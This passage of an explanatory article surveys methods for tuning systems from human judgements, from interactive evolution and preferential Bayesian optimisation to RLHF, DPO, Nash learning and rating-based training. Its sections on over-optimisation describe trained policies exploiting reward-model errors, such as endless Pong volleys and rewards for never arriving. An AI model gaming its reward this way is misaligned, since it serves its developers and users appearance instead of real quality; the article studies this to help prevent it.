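| Settings | Candidates | Time to watch them all, at 10 seconds each | Candidates after halving every range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10,000 | 28 hours | 625 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 116 days | 15,625 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 32 years | 390,625 |

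A person can carefully judge perhaps dozens of candidates. Halving four ranges leaves 1/16 of the space and halving eight leaves 1/256, but even the smallest number in the last column is too many to watch. Each halving may also remove the best value from its range. If each has an independent 90% chance of keeping that value, the best candidate remains after four halvings 66% of the time and after eight only 43%.

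Somebody also has to choose which few dozen candidates the person sees, because ranges alone leave too many to judge. This is feasible because neighbouring candidates usually look alike, so one judgement gives information about many of them.

### Interactive evolution and tired evaluators

The oldest family of methods borrows from animal breeding. In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew insect-like figures from a few numbers, such as the angles of their branches, and bred new figures from the ones he picked. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on such systems, with uses from computer graphics to hearing aids. They repeat four steps:

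1. Propose: the program generates a small population of candidates, at first at random.
2. Display: it shows them side by side, or plays them one after another if they are sounds or movements.
3. Select: the person picks the ones she likes, or rates each one.
4. Vary: the program combines the settings of the selected candidates and changes a few at random, which gives the next population.

If the owner picks one wipe with speed 20 and pressure 5 and another with speed 40 and pressure 8, a descendant might combine the first's speed of 20 with the second's pressure of 8. A random change might then raise its pressure to 9. SBART, an art program that Takagi describes, shows 20 images per generation and breeds the next 20 from the user's favourites until the user is satisfied.

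Takagi calls human fatigue the biggest remaining problem. He puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations. A person can compare only as many images as fit on the screen, or as many sounds as they can remember. With 20 images per generation and 20 generations, a user sees 400 candidates, which is 4% of the space with four settings and 0.0004% with eight. Small populations also make the search worse, because when none of the selected candidates has a particular useful value, only a random change can bring it back.

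Some remedies for fatigue have worked in tests on people. Nobody can reliably tell a 62 from a 63 on a hundred-point scale, and trying is tiring. Takagi reports that scales with five or seven levels reduced fatigue significantly. The coarser ratings slowed the search in simulation, but the slowdown became significant only after several tens or hundreds of generations, by which time a human evaluator would have stopped. In a system for reconstructing a remembered face, users could freeze a feature once it looked right. Each step then took 30% longer, but the whole search took less time and the final faces were closer to the target. Freezing a feature removes its settings from the search, so users shrank the search space as they went.

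Other remedies looked good only in simulation. Researchers trained a model to predict a user's ratings and displayed the candidates in the predicted order to make them easier to compare. The predictions were good, but tests with people found no significant reduction in fatigue. Predicting ratings is hard partly because users rate candidates relative to the others on the screen, so a "good" from an early generation may not mean the same as a "good" from a late one. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, also found that people's preferences changed easily while they interacted with the robot.

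### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses every judgement so far to choose the next candidate, whereas breeding makes little use of the candidates the person rejected. It builds a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that estimates the quality of each untested candidate and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty is small near candidates the person has judged and large far from them.

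The program then needs a rule for choosing what to test. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best wipe so far has a quality of 6. Candidate A lies close to it, and the model predicts a quality of 6.5 with near certainty. Candidate B lies in an unexplored region, and the model predicts a 3 or an 8 with equal probability. B has the lower average, 5.5, but its expected improvement is ½ × 2 = 1, against 0.5 for A, so the program tests B. (A real Gaussian process uses bell curves instead of two outcomes.) If B turns out to be a 3, the estimates for nearby candidates fall too, and the program can skip them without showing them to anyone. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists exoskeletons, wearable interfaces and haptic displays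 among the applications where testing fewer candidates on people matters.

The standard version needs a numerical score for each test, and people are bad at scoring. To give a wipe 6 out of 10, the owner would have to know what a 10 looks like, and her scale may drift as she sees more. In 2007 Eric Brochu and others therefore adapted the method to use pairwise comparisons, where the person says only which of two candidates is better. The program infers quality scores that would make her answers likely, then proceeds as before. Researchers call this preferential Bayesian optimisation.

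Coutinho, Castillo and Reis (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop controller tuning using Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, used an outside expert's preferences to tune a simulated industrial controller with two settings. The expert wanted a fast and stable response with little overshoot and moderate control action. He compared pairs of response curves, 30 from an initial spread of settings and 10 that the algorithm chose. He then compared the final result with those of random search and of a method that optimises two numerical measures. He preferred the comparison-based result in three of five trials, and in all five when the researchers repeated the exercise with half the experiments.

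A person choosing blindly among three options would pick a given one at least three times out of five about 21% of the time, so the first result is weak evidence. Five out of five is much stronger evidence, since it would happen by chance about once in 243 attempts. Still, the test involved one expert and a problem with two settings.

### One slider or one plane at a time

Comparing two candidates takes little effort but yields little information, so a search over many settings may need many comparisons. *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds* (Koyama, Sato and colleagues, 2017) replaces the pair with a slider. One end of the slider is the best candidate so far, and the other is the candidate with the highest expected improvement. Moving the slider changes all the settings together. If the ends are (speed 20, pressure 4) and (speed 40, pressure 8), the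 midpoint is (speed 30, pressure 6). The person stops where the result looks best, and the program records that this point is better than both ends. It then updates its model and chooses the ends of the next slider.

They tested the method on photographs with six adjustable settings, including brightness, contrast and colour balance, and paid online workers to judge the results. In each of a search's 15 rounds, the system sent out seven slider tasks at 5 cents each, waited for at least five answers and used the median position. Each worker did the task twice, the second time with the slider reversed, and the system discarded the answers of anyone whose two positions differed by more than a quarter of the slider's length. Each photograph cost $5.25 and took about 68 minutes on average.

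Other workers then chose among the original photograph, the crowd's version, and automatic corrections by Photoshop and Lightroom. For each of six photographs, the crowd's version received between 23 and 32 of the 33 votes. Koyama and colleagues conclude only that their method can find what most people like, not that it is better than the software. That is fair, since the voters were similar to the people who had tuned the photographs.

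Another test compared the slider with choosing between two or four images. Workers tried to match a reference picture, so the researchers knew the right answer. Each slider task took less than twice as long as a choice task, and the search converged more than twice as fast, so the slider took less human time overall. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the researchers ran only three searches per method. They measured time but not tiredness, and an owner working alone would have to answer every question herself.

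*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) is meant for such a single user. It extends the line to a plane, a two-dimensional slice through the search space. The program displays a grid of options from across the plane. The user clicks on the best one, and the program shows a finer grid around it. After a few zooms, the user has found the best option in that plane, and the program chooses the next plane. With ten levels in each dimension, a plane contains 100 options, but the user needs to look at only some of them.

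In simulations with artificial quality functions, the plane method needed fewer rounds than the slider method. A small preliminary user study suggested that novices could use the plane method to enhance photographs with 12 settings, which give a trillion candidates at ten levels each. The slides of a Japanese talk by Koyama (2023), *好みを学習して支援するデザイン支援システム* ("Design support systems that learn preferences"), show one photograph visibly improved after four rounds. Each round includes several zooms, so the user made more than four judgements. The method also assumes that the user's taste stays the same, which the robot study by Suga and colleagues gives some reason to doubt.

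Programs can also ask fewer questions by starting from what earlier users liked. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) proposes this for visual design, where tastes in one task often resemble tastes in another. The reduction depends on how closely the new user resembles the earlier ones.

### When the range excludes the best value

All these methods search only inside the ranges. Suppose that the quality of a wipe depends on pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1, and peaks at 0.8:

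quality = 10 − 50 × (pressure − 0.8)²

The engineer has set the pressure range from 0 to 0.6. Quality rises throughout this range, from 2 at 0.4 to 5.5 at 0.5 and 8 at 0.6. The owner therefore prefers the higher pressure in every comparison, and the search settles on 0.6. She answered every question correctly but got an 8, when a setting outside the range would have given her a 10. More comparisons would only strengthen the model's estimate that 0.6 is best.

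If a range excludes the best value, the person's later choices gather at its edge, whereas they fall on both sides of the best value if the range includes it. For example, if nine of the owner's last ten choices have pressures between 0.55 and 0.6, the engineer should suspect that the range is too narrow.

Early in a search, Bayesian optimisation often proposes candidates at the boundary because its uncertainty is greatest there, as Koyama and colleagues observed with their two-image and four-image comparisons. The engineer should therefore look at what the person chose, not at what the program proposed. With many settings, most candidates are near some edge by chance. If "near" means the outer tenth at either end of a range, 59% of candidates are near at least one edge with four settings, and 83% with eight. Only repeated choices at the same edge of the same setting mean much.

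The interface can also hide the symptom. Koyama and colleagues suspected that people feel uncomfortable choosing the very end of a slider, so they suggest extending the line to 1.25 times its length. Without such an allowance, an owner who wants the maximum pressure may stop a little short of it, and her preferred pressure will appear to lie inside the range.

A range can still be too narrow when the chosen values stay away from its edges. Suppose quality has a second, lower peak of 9 at a pressure of 0.3, perhaps because a light touch also avoids streaks. The search would settle there because 9 beats the 8 available at the edge, and the results would give no sign that quality reaches 10 at a pressure of 0.8.

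### Who sets the ranges, and how to widen them

Usually the designer sets the ranges and someone else judges the results. The workers in the photograph study received a slider whose range was already set, and could not ask for more contrast than it allowed. The evaluator is often the first to notice that every candidate is too gentle, but she can't report this if she can only say which of two candidates is better. A button for "both are too gentle" would let her report it.

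Hardware sets some of the limits on parameter ranges, as it did for the joints of Kim and colleagues' walking robots. Coutinho and colleagues let the controller's gain vary from 1 to 20 and its integral time from 10 to 300, and note that a model of the process would allow better-informed ranges. In their five shorter trials, the settings that the expert preferred had gains between 9.3 and 11.1 and integral times between 67.5 and 114. These spans cover about 9% and 16% of the respective ranges and lie well away from the edges. Given these results, an engineer tuning a similar process could reasonably start with narrower ranges, though preferably after asking a second expert.

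Experience probably matters more for setting ranges than for judging results. Takagi describes a study of computer graphics lighting in which interactive evolution helped novices but gave experienced designers no significant benefit, because they already knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly. Setting a good range requires that knowledge. If no such expert is available, the engineer can test the ranges before the search begins by running the robot with each setting at its lowest and highest value while the others stay in the middle. This takes two runs per setting. If the owner finds the highest pressure still too light, the range needs to be wider. The check can miss cases where two settings matter only in combination.

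People also try to steer a search through the answers they give it. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020), 21 participants saw a curve and reported its height at each point a Bayesian optimiser chose. Many gave false heights to push the optimiser towards the peak, and on average the participants found higher points than the same optimiser did with honest answers. They could see both the true curve and the optimiser's model, which no ordinary evaluator can. Exaggeration can only move a search within its parameter ranges, so an owner who overstates a preference for the heaviest available wipe still won't get a heavier one.

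A narrow range is easier to notice when designers can change the settings directly, because a designer who keeps pushing a slider to its limit knows she wants a value beyond it. Koyama raises the concern that designers who only answer a program's questions lose their sense of control, and presents an alternative where the designer moves the sliders freely while the program tracks her changes and offers suggestions she can ignore.

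The program can keep the earlier judgements after a range is widened during a search, because the owner's preference for a pressure of 0.6 over 0.5 still holds. It must, however, have stored the settings in physical units and not as fractions of the old range. Its uncertainty will be high in the new region, so it will soon propose candidates there.

The engineer should widen only the range where the choices gather. Raising the pressure limit from 0.6 to 0.8 makes the search space a third larger, but extending all four ranges by a third would more than triple it. In the example, choices would gather at 0.8 just as they had at 0.6, so the engineer has to raise the limit past the peak, say to 1.0, to see them stay at 0.8. The best speed or wetness may also have changed, because the earlier settings compensated for too little pressure. The owner should therefore compare a few candidates on those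 settings again.

People can also narrow a search after it has started. Takagi describes a scheduling system for hospital nurses in which the head nurse reviewed a computed schedule, added constraints for anything unacceptable, and restarted the search. Other methods let people mark whole regions to avoid, such as uncomfortable gaits or parts of a design space.

If the engineer capped the pressure because more would crack a glass table, we should expect the owner's choices to cluster at 0.6, and the cap should stay. Her comparisons show that she would like a firmer wipe, but she based them on the streaks, so they contain no information about the strength of the glass.

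## Training a policy from pairwise comparisons

An owner can compare a few dozen wipes when her robot has four open settings. A neural network has thousands or even billions of adjustable parameters, and reinforcement learning may need millions of trials to train it. Nobody can judge that many. Preference-based training therefore fits a reward model to the evaluator's choices and uses it to judge the rest. It repeats five steps:

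1. Sample: the current policy acts, and a program cuts pairs of short clips from its trajectories.
2. Compare: the evaluator says which clip in each pair is better.
3. Fit: the program adjusts the reward model until its scores predict her choices.
4. Train: a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted score.
5. Repeat: the improved policy supplies new clips.

### From choices to scores

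The fitting step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all systems use the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If A has score r_A and B has score r_B, the chance that a person chooses A is:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

For scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring option is preferred is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%.

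The program fits the scores to people's choices by reducing a total loss. Each comparison adds −log P to the total, where P is the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. If people chose A in 90 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(90/10), about 2.2. The estimate of how much better A is therefore depends on how often people disagree. If everyone always chooses A, we can tell only that the difference is large.

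### The 2017 experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this approach work with deep neural networks on complex tasks. Evaluators watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the one they preferred, declared a tie or skipped the pair. Each clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the predicted probability that an evaluator would prefer the higher-scoring clip never exceeded 95%, however large the difference in scores.

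| Task | Comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, but failure to pass the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Success |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | about 1,300 | Success for much of the time |

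The last three matter most here, because nobody had a reward function for them. The backflip took less than an hour of human time.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. On the robot tasks and Atari games, each result with human evaluators came from a single training run. The researchers themselves made the comparisons for two of the robot tasks and for all three new behaviours, so those evaluators understood the algorithm.

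Repeating the loop was essential. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on clips from an untrained policy. Training then maximised a reward that captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless volleys.

The main use of the method has since moved to language models, where people call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each whole answer one score. The policy now starts as a language model already trained on human-written examples instead of starting from scratch, and developers usually try to keep it close to that starting model.

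### A bound on how far the policy may move

The usual way to do this is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *UMM-RM* (2025) gives the standard form. For an answer y, training uses

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely to give an answer, that answer loses 2.3β points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, measured in units called nats.

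The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that a nonsensical answer scores 5 points more than ordinary answers because of a flaw in the reward model, and that the starting model gives it once in a million times. Its probability rises about 148-fold, to 0.015%, at β = 1, and to 99.8% at β = 0.25.

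The penalty therefore restricts the search, much as a parameter range does, but it restricts the policy's outputs instead of its parameters. A developer can also write the penalty as a constraint, maximising the score while keeping the divergence below a limit K. β then acts as the Lagrange multiplier.

Like a narrow parameter range, this bound also makes good answers hard to reach if the starting model rarely gives them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) accepts that the KL penalty significantly reduces reward hacking, but argues that it restricts what the policy can learn and can make the result worse.

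### What happens when training goes too far

The further a policy moves from the starting model, the more it can exploit the reward model's errors, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. Measuring it takes more human judgements than most groups can afford, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model whose scores counted as the truth. Gao and colleagues used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and fitted smaller reward models to most of them. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

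The true score first rose and then fell, while the predicted score kept rising. For the simplest method, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, the true score followed

d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true score peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats. At 25 nats, the entire gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

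Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models predicted choices barely better than chance. The widely used KL penalty did not change the true score at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

They did not find a clear rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

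√(min(log M, K))

They compare training to picking the best of many random draws. The best of a million draws from a bell curve is not much better than the best of a thousand. Similarly, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the gain by a factor of only √2, or 41%. The smaller of the two terms determines the gain, so a budget well above log M adds risk without benefit. They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

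Taken literally and ignoring constants, this result implies that a limit of 14 nats needs about 1.2 million comparisons, while a limit of 7 nats needs about 1,100. The tighter limit gives up 29% of the gain but needs about a thousandth of the comparisons. I would not rely on the exact numbers, since the theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, and this study too used a reward model in place of people. But the number of comparisons needed should fall very steeply as the limit tightens.

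A penalty on steep gradients can replace the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this approach with no penalty, a KL penalty, and a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model. Training without a penalty usually brought only a modest improvement, and the KL penalty did better. The gradient penalty usually did best, especially with weak reward models. These results need not contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at the same divergence, because a run without a penalty can continue past the point where its performance peaks.

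Developers cannot use any of these methods to tell when the true score has peaked, because the predicted score keeps rising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the final system on fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must be

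r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. The program can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly on the choices.

Suppose β is 0.5, and the policy has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B. The implied difference in scores is 0.5 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.69, so the policy in effect predicts that evaluators choose A two times out of three. If they choose A more often than that, training raises A's probability further relative to B's.

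*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and reports results similar to or better than those of RLHF with almost no tuning. It left open whether over-optimisation would also occur with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it does. That study used GPT-4's preferences as the true score, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. This makes sense, because DPO still fits a scalar reward to a limited set of choices.

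### When no score fits the choices

Both methods recover a single number for each output, so they help when nobody can write down a suitable reward, as with the backflip, but not when no such reward exists.

Suppose that three people share a kitchen and rank three cleaning routines.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

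Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can agree with all three majorities, because it would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. If all three people judge every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the routines equal scores and predicts a 50% preference for each pair, although 67% of the judgments on each pair favor the same routine. More comparisons don't change this prediction. If Ana supplies slightly more of the data than the others, A gets the highest score and the trained robot always uses A, which is Ben's last choice.

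Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals also have such cycles. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that a true reward function may not exist where people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, such as aesthetic ones. Limits on averages are probably a more common problem for a single owner, and a separate model of costs can address them.

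Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the single score. They train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In the kitchen, always using A loses to always using C, since 67% of judgements favour C. Choosing each routine a third of the time wins 50% of judgements against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more.

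Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive to who is in the sample. In their example, three groups of people have preferences that form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, maximising a fitted reward always selects one answer. If they make up 40%, 30% and 30%, it always selects a different one. The equilibrium is a mix of answers, and the same change in population only moves its proportions from 35%, 35% and 30% to 30%, 30% and 40%.

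Whether that is better depends on what the people want. With equal mixing, Ana, Ben and Cleo each get their best, middle and worst routine equally often. This is fairer than always giving Ben his worst, but it doesn't improve the average rank of the routines they get. A robot that knew who was using the kitchen could give each of them their first choice every time. The equilibrium is a reasonable compromise if the robot can't know who is there.

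The two approaches can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, as Munos and colleagues also show. Suppose one policy always produces answers that score 1, and another produces answers that score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. A developer who maximises the average score would choose the second policy, which averages 2, but people would prefer its answer to the first policy's only about 42% of the time.

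To train the policy, the program generates one answer from the current policy and one from a mixture of that policy and the starting model. The preference model compares the two answers, and its output is the reward. Training still increases a numerical reward, but the reward for an answer now depends on the answer it is compared with. The policy can still exploit errors in the preference model, so the method keeps a KL penalty.

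On a summarisation task, the best Nash policy beat an RLHF policy in about 60% of comparisons judged by a large language model. Other variants of the method did worse than RLHF. Munos and colleagues say the comparison is not meant to show that either approach is superior, because the two rely on different learned models. No people judged these summaries, so the test does not show whether users would notice the difference. Later work has mostly improved the algorithms, as in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), or applied the idea elsewhere. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends it to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

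### Changing how people choose

A reward model can also go wrong because people do not choose between clips the way the formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward within each clip, called the partial return. People may instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were. Researchers model this as regret, which is how much reward a clip's choices lose compared with the best possible ones.

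In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's choices to fit the assumed preference model. Their task was a grid game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 at its destination. Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the destination that collect two coins, and another shows three moves straight towards it. The partial returns are −1 and −3, so a model based on partial return favours the first clip. But the first vehicle ends up six moves further from the destination, which makes its best possible final score 4 points lower, so a model based on regret favours the second.

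The researchers taught every participant the true rewards, so they could calculate which clip each rule favoured. They then tried three interventions, each with a control group and a separate group for each rule:

- Display: participants saw each clip's partial return or regret while choosing.
- Training: participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback.
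- Wording: the researchers changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

In another experiment, people trained in the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game. The table shows the share of choices that matched the intended rule.

| Intervention | Intended rule | People (treated / control) | Control | Treated |
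| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
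| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Display and training had clear effects, while wording had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. In a version of the game with random outcomes, wording did not significantly increase the match with either rule it was meant to encourage. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people, and participants in that group reported more difficulty focusing.

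The groups were small, and the statistical tests treat each person's roughly 50 choices as separate observations, so they probably overstate the certainty. The researchers also excluded 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment and 19 of 49 from the training experiment for failing checks of attention and understanding. Those 19 were nine people each from the control and partial-return groups but only one from the regret group. The trained groups also got a different question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the effect of training includes an effect of wording.

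Better agreement with the rule usually produced better reward models, but training in partial return was an exception. People followed that rule more closely after the training, but reward models fitted to their choices led to good behaviour less often than those fitted to the control group's choices. The likely cause is that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 2 points to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but it turns a loss of 1 point per move into a gain of 1, so a vehicle could collect more reward by never arriving. Clips that end early at the destination help rule out such rewards, and the researchers suspected that their data lacked these clips. Results improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons that included them.

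Participants' own opinions help show whether the interventions improved the data or dictated the answers. The researchers asked the trained groups how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. Training in regret seems to have helped people apply a standard they already accepted, while training in partial return made people choose by a rule they often thought was wrong. Their choices became easier for the algorithm to interpret, but they were weaker evidence of what the participants would have preferred.

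In most of the control groups, people's choices already matched regret far more often than partial return. Using regret in the formula therefore seems a better first step than training people to choose by partial return, although regret is harder to compute.

Training people to calculate a score also requires that the score exist. The participants could add up coins and moves because the researchers had told them what each was worth. A robot owner who can't say how many clean plates make up for one scuffed wall can't calculate a score, though she could still answer the question about better decision-making. If a developer trained Ana, Ben and Cleo to choose by a common score, the cycle in their preferences would disappear from the data, and the reward model would fit well even though they still disagreed.

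## Ratings, named attributes and verbal comments

When the owner compares two wipes, she cannot say that both are bad or what she would change about either. She can say more by rating each wipe separately, by asking for more or less of a particular quality, or by describing in her own words what the robot should do differently.

### Ratings

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an evaluator watches one short clip at a time and assigns it to a class such as bad, neutral or good. These ratings are ordinal, meaning the classes have an order but no set distance between them.

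The reward model predicts a total reward for each clip. The program rescales these totals to run from 0 to 1 and divides the scale into one interval per class. If a clip has a rescaled total R, and class i covers the interval from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, the predicted probability of that class is proportional to

exp(−k × (R − bᵢ) × (R − bᵢ₊₁))

The product of the two brackets is negative only when R lies inside the interval, so the class containing R is the most likely. The setting k reflects how noisy the ratings are.

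The boundaries come from the ratings. Suppose the owner rates four wipes bad, three neutral and three good. The program sorts the wipes by predicted total, then puts one boundary midway between the fourth and fifth and the other midway between the seventh and eighth. If the boundaries fall at 0.4 and 0.7 and k is 10, the model gives a wipe with a total of 0.8 a 63% probability of being rated good, 35% neutral and 2% bad. As with comparisons, the loss is −log of the probability of her actual answer, so a rating of "good" adds 0.46 and "bad" adds 3.86. Strict and lenient evaluators can both use the method because the boundaries depend on the share of wipes each person puts in each category.

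If the owner keeps to one standard, her ten ratings also put 33 of the 45 pairs in order. In each of the other 12 pairs, both members are in the same class, so the ratings don't rank one above the other. For this reason, White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and refining the result with comparisons.

To test how many classes work best, one of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running robot using between two and eight classes, with three training runs for each number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. With too many classes, it is hard to define each one clearly and to rate consistently. In tests with simulated ratings, a walking robot learned better with more classes, but a four-legged robot learned worse.

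White and colleagues also recruited 20 people who did not know the tasks. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. They found rating less demanding, less discouraging and less frustrating, but liked the two methods equally. On the two tasks with a known reward, robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Ratings had a consistent advantage among the three most successful participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because the researchers selected those participants by their results.

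The evidence that rating is easy comes from participants who used only two classes, good and bad. Two classes trained the robot less well in the test that varied the number of classes. Rating with three or five classes may still be easier than making comparisons, but the study did not measure this.

Ratings can also become less informative as training proceeds. If the robot improves until nearly every clip is good, further ratings add little, and White and colleagues warn that having ratings spread so unevenly across the classes can harm the reward model. Their participants had watched examples of good and bad behaviour beforehand, whereas an owner without such examples has to form a standard while she rates.

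### Named attributes

A household robot should perhaps walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. Its owner could not write a formula for soft walking, but she can tell when a walk is too loud. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2023), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, let her ask for more or less of such a quality. Most of the work happens before she sees the robot:

1. The builders put clips in order by each attribute, for example from the softest walk to the heaviest. A model learns from these orderings to score any clip. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the question is which clip is softer, not which is better.
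2. A second model learns a reward function that takes target scores as inputs. It gives more reward to clips whose scores are closer to the targets. The program creates the training labels for this step from the first model's scores, so it needs no further human labels.
3. The user watches a clip and asks for more or less of an attribute. The program changes the target, produces a new clip, and repeats this until she is satisfied.

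The third step is a binary search. Suppose the builders' clips have step-size scores from 0 to 20. The robot first aims for 10. If the user asks for smaller steps, it tries 5, and if she then asks for larger ones, it tries 7.5. Three answers leave an eighth of the original range. The answer "smaller" carries little more information than a choice between two clips, but it is more useful because the program already has a score for step size. With comparisons, the reward model would first have to learn from her choices that step size matters.

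The researchers set 20 target behaviours for each of four simulated tasks and allowed up to 500 answers per target. The averages below include only successful attempts.

| Task | Targets reached with attributes | Answers needed | Targets reached with comparisons | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing lanes in a car | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Lifting an object | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
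| Crawling like a snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | not given |
| Walking | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

In a summary for general readers, Guan (2023) claims that users need less than a tenth as many labels as they would with comparisons. The table supports this, with ratios between 23 and 57.

However, a program simulated these users. According to the appendix of the longer version, *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022), it measured softness by how fast the feet moved and landed, and generated the feedback from that. A real owner may judge softness by the noise, or change her mind. Each target was also a combination of attributes that the system had already learned, so the test left out users who wanted something else. This favours the attribute method over comparisons, which do not depend on a list of attributes.

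The figures also exclude the builders' labels. Learning two attributes took around 200 labelled clips and the orderings among them. Later users can reuse the learned attributes, so the labelling effort per user falls as more people use them.

The builders' clips also limit the search, much as a parameter range does, because the binary search starts from the lowest and highest scores in those clips. The method failed more often near these extremes. In one case the target for step size rose from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps did not get longer and the search got stuck. The attribute scores were still accurate at the extremes, but the second model had failed to turn the new target into a reward for longer steps.

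### Sliders that work during the task

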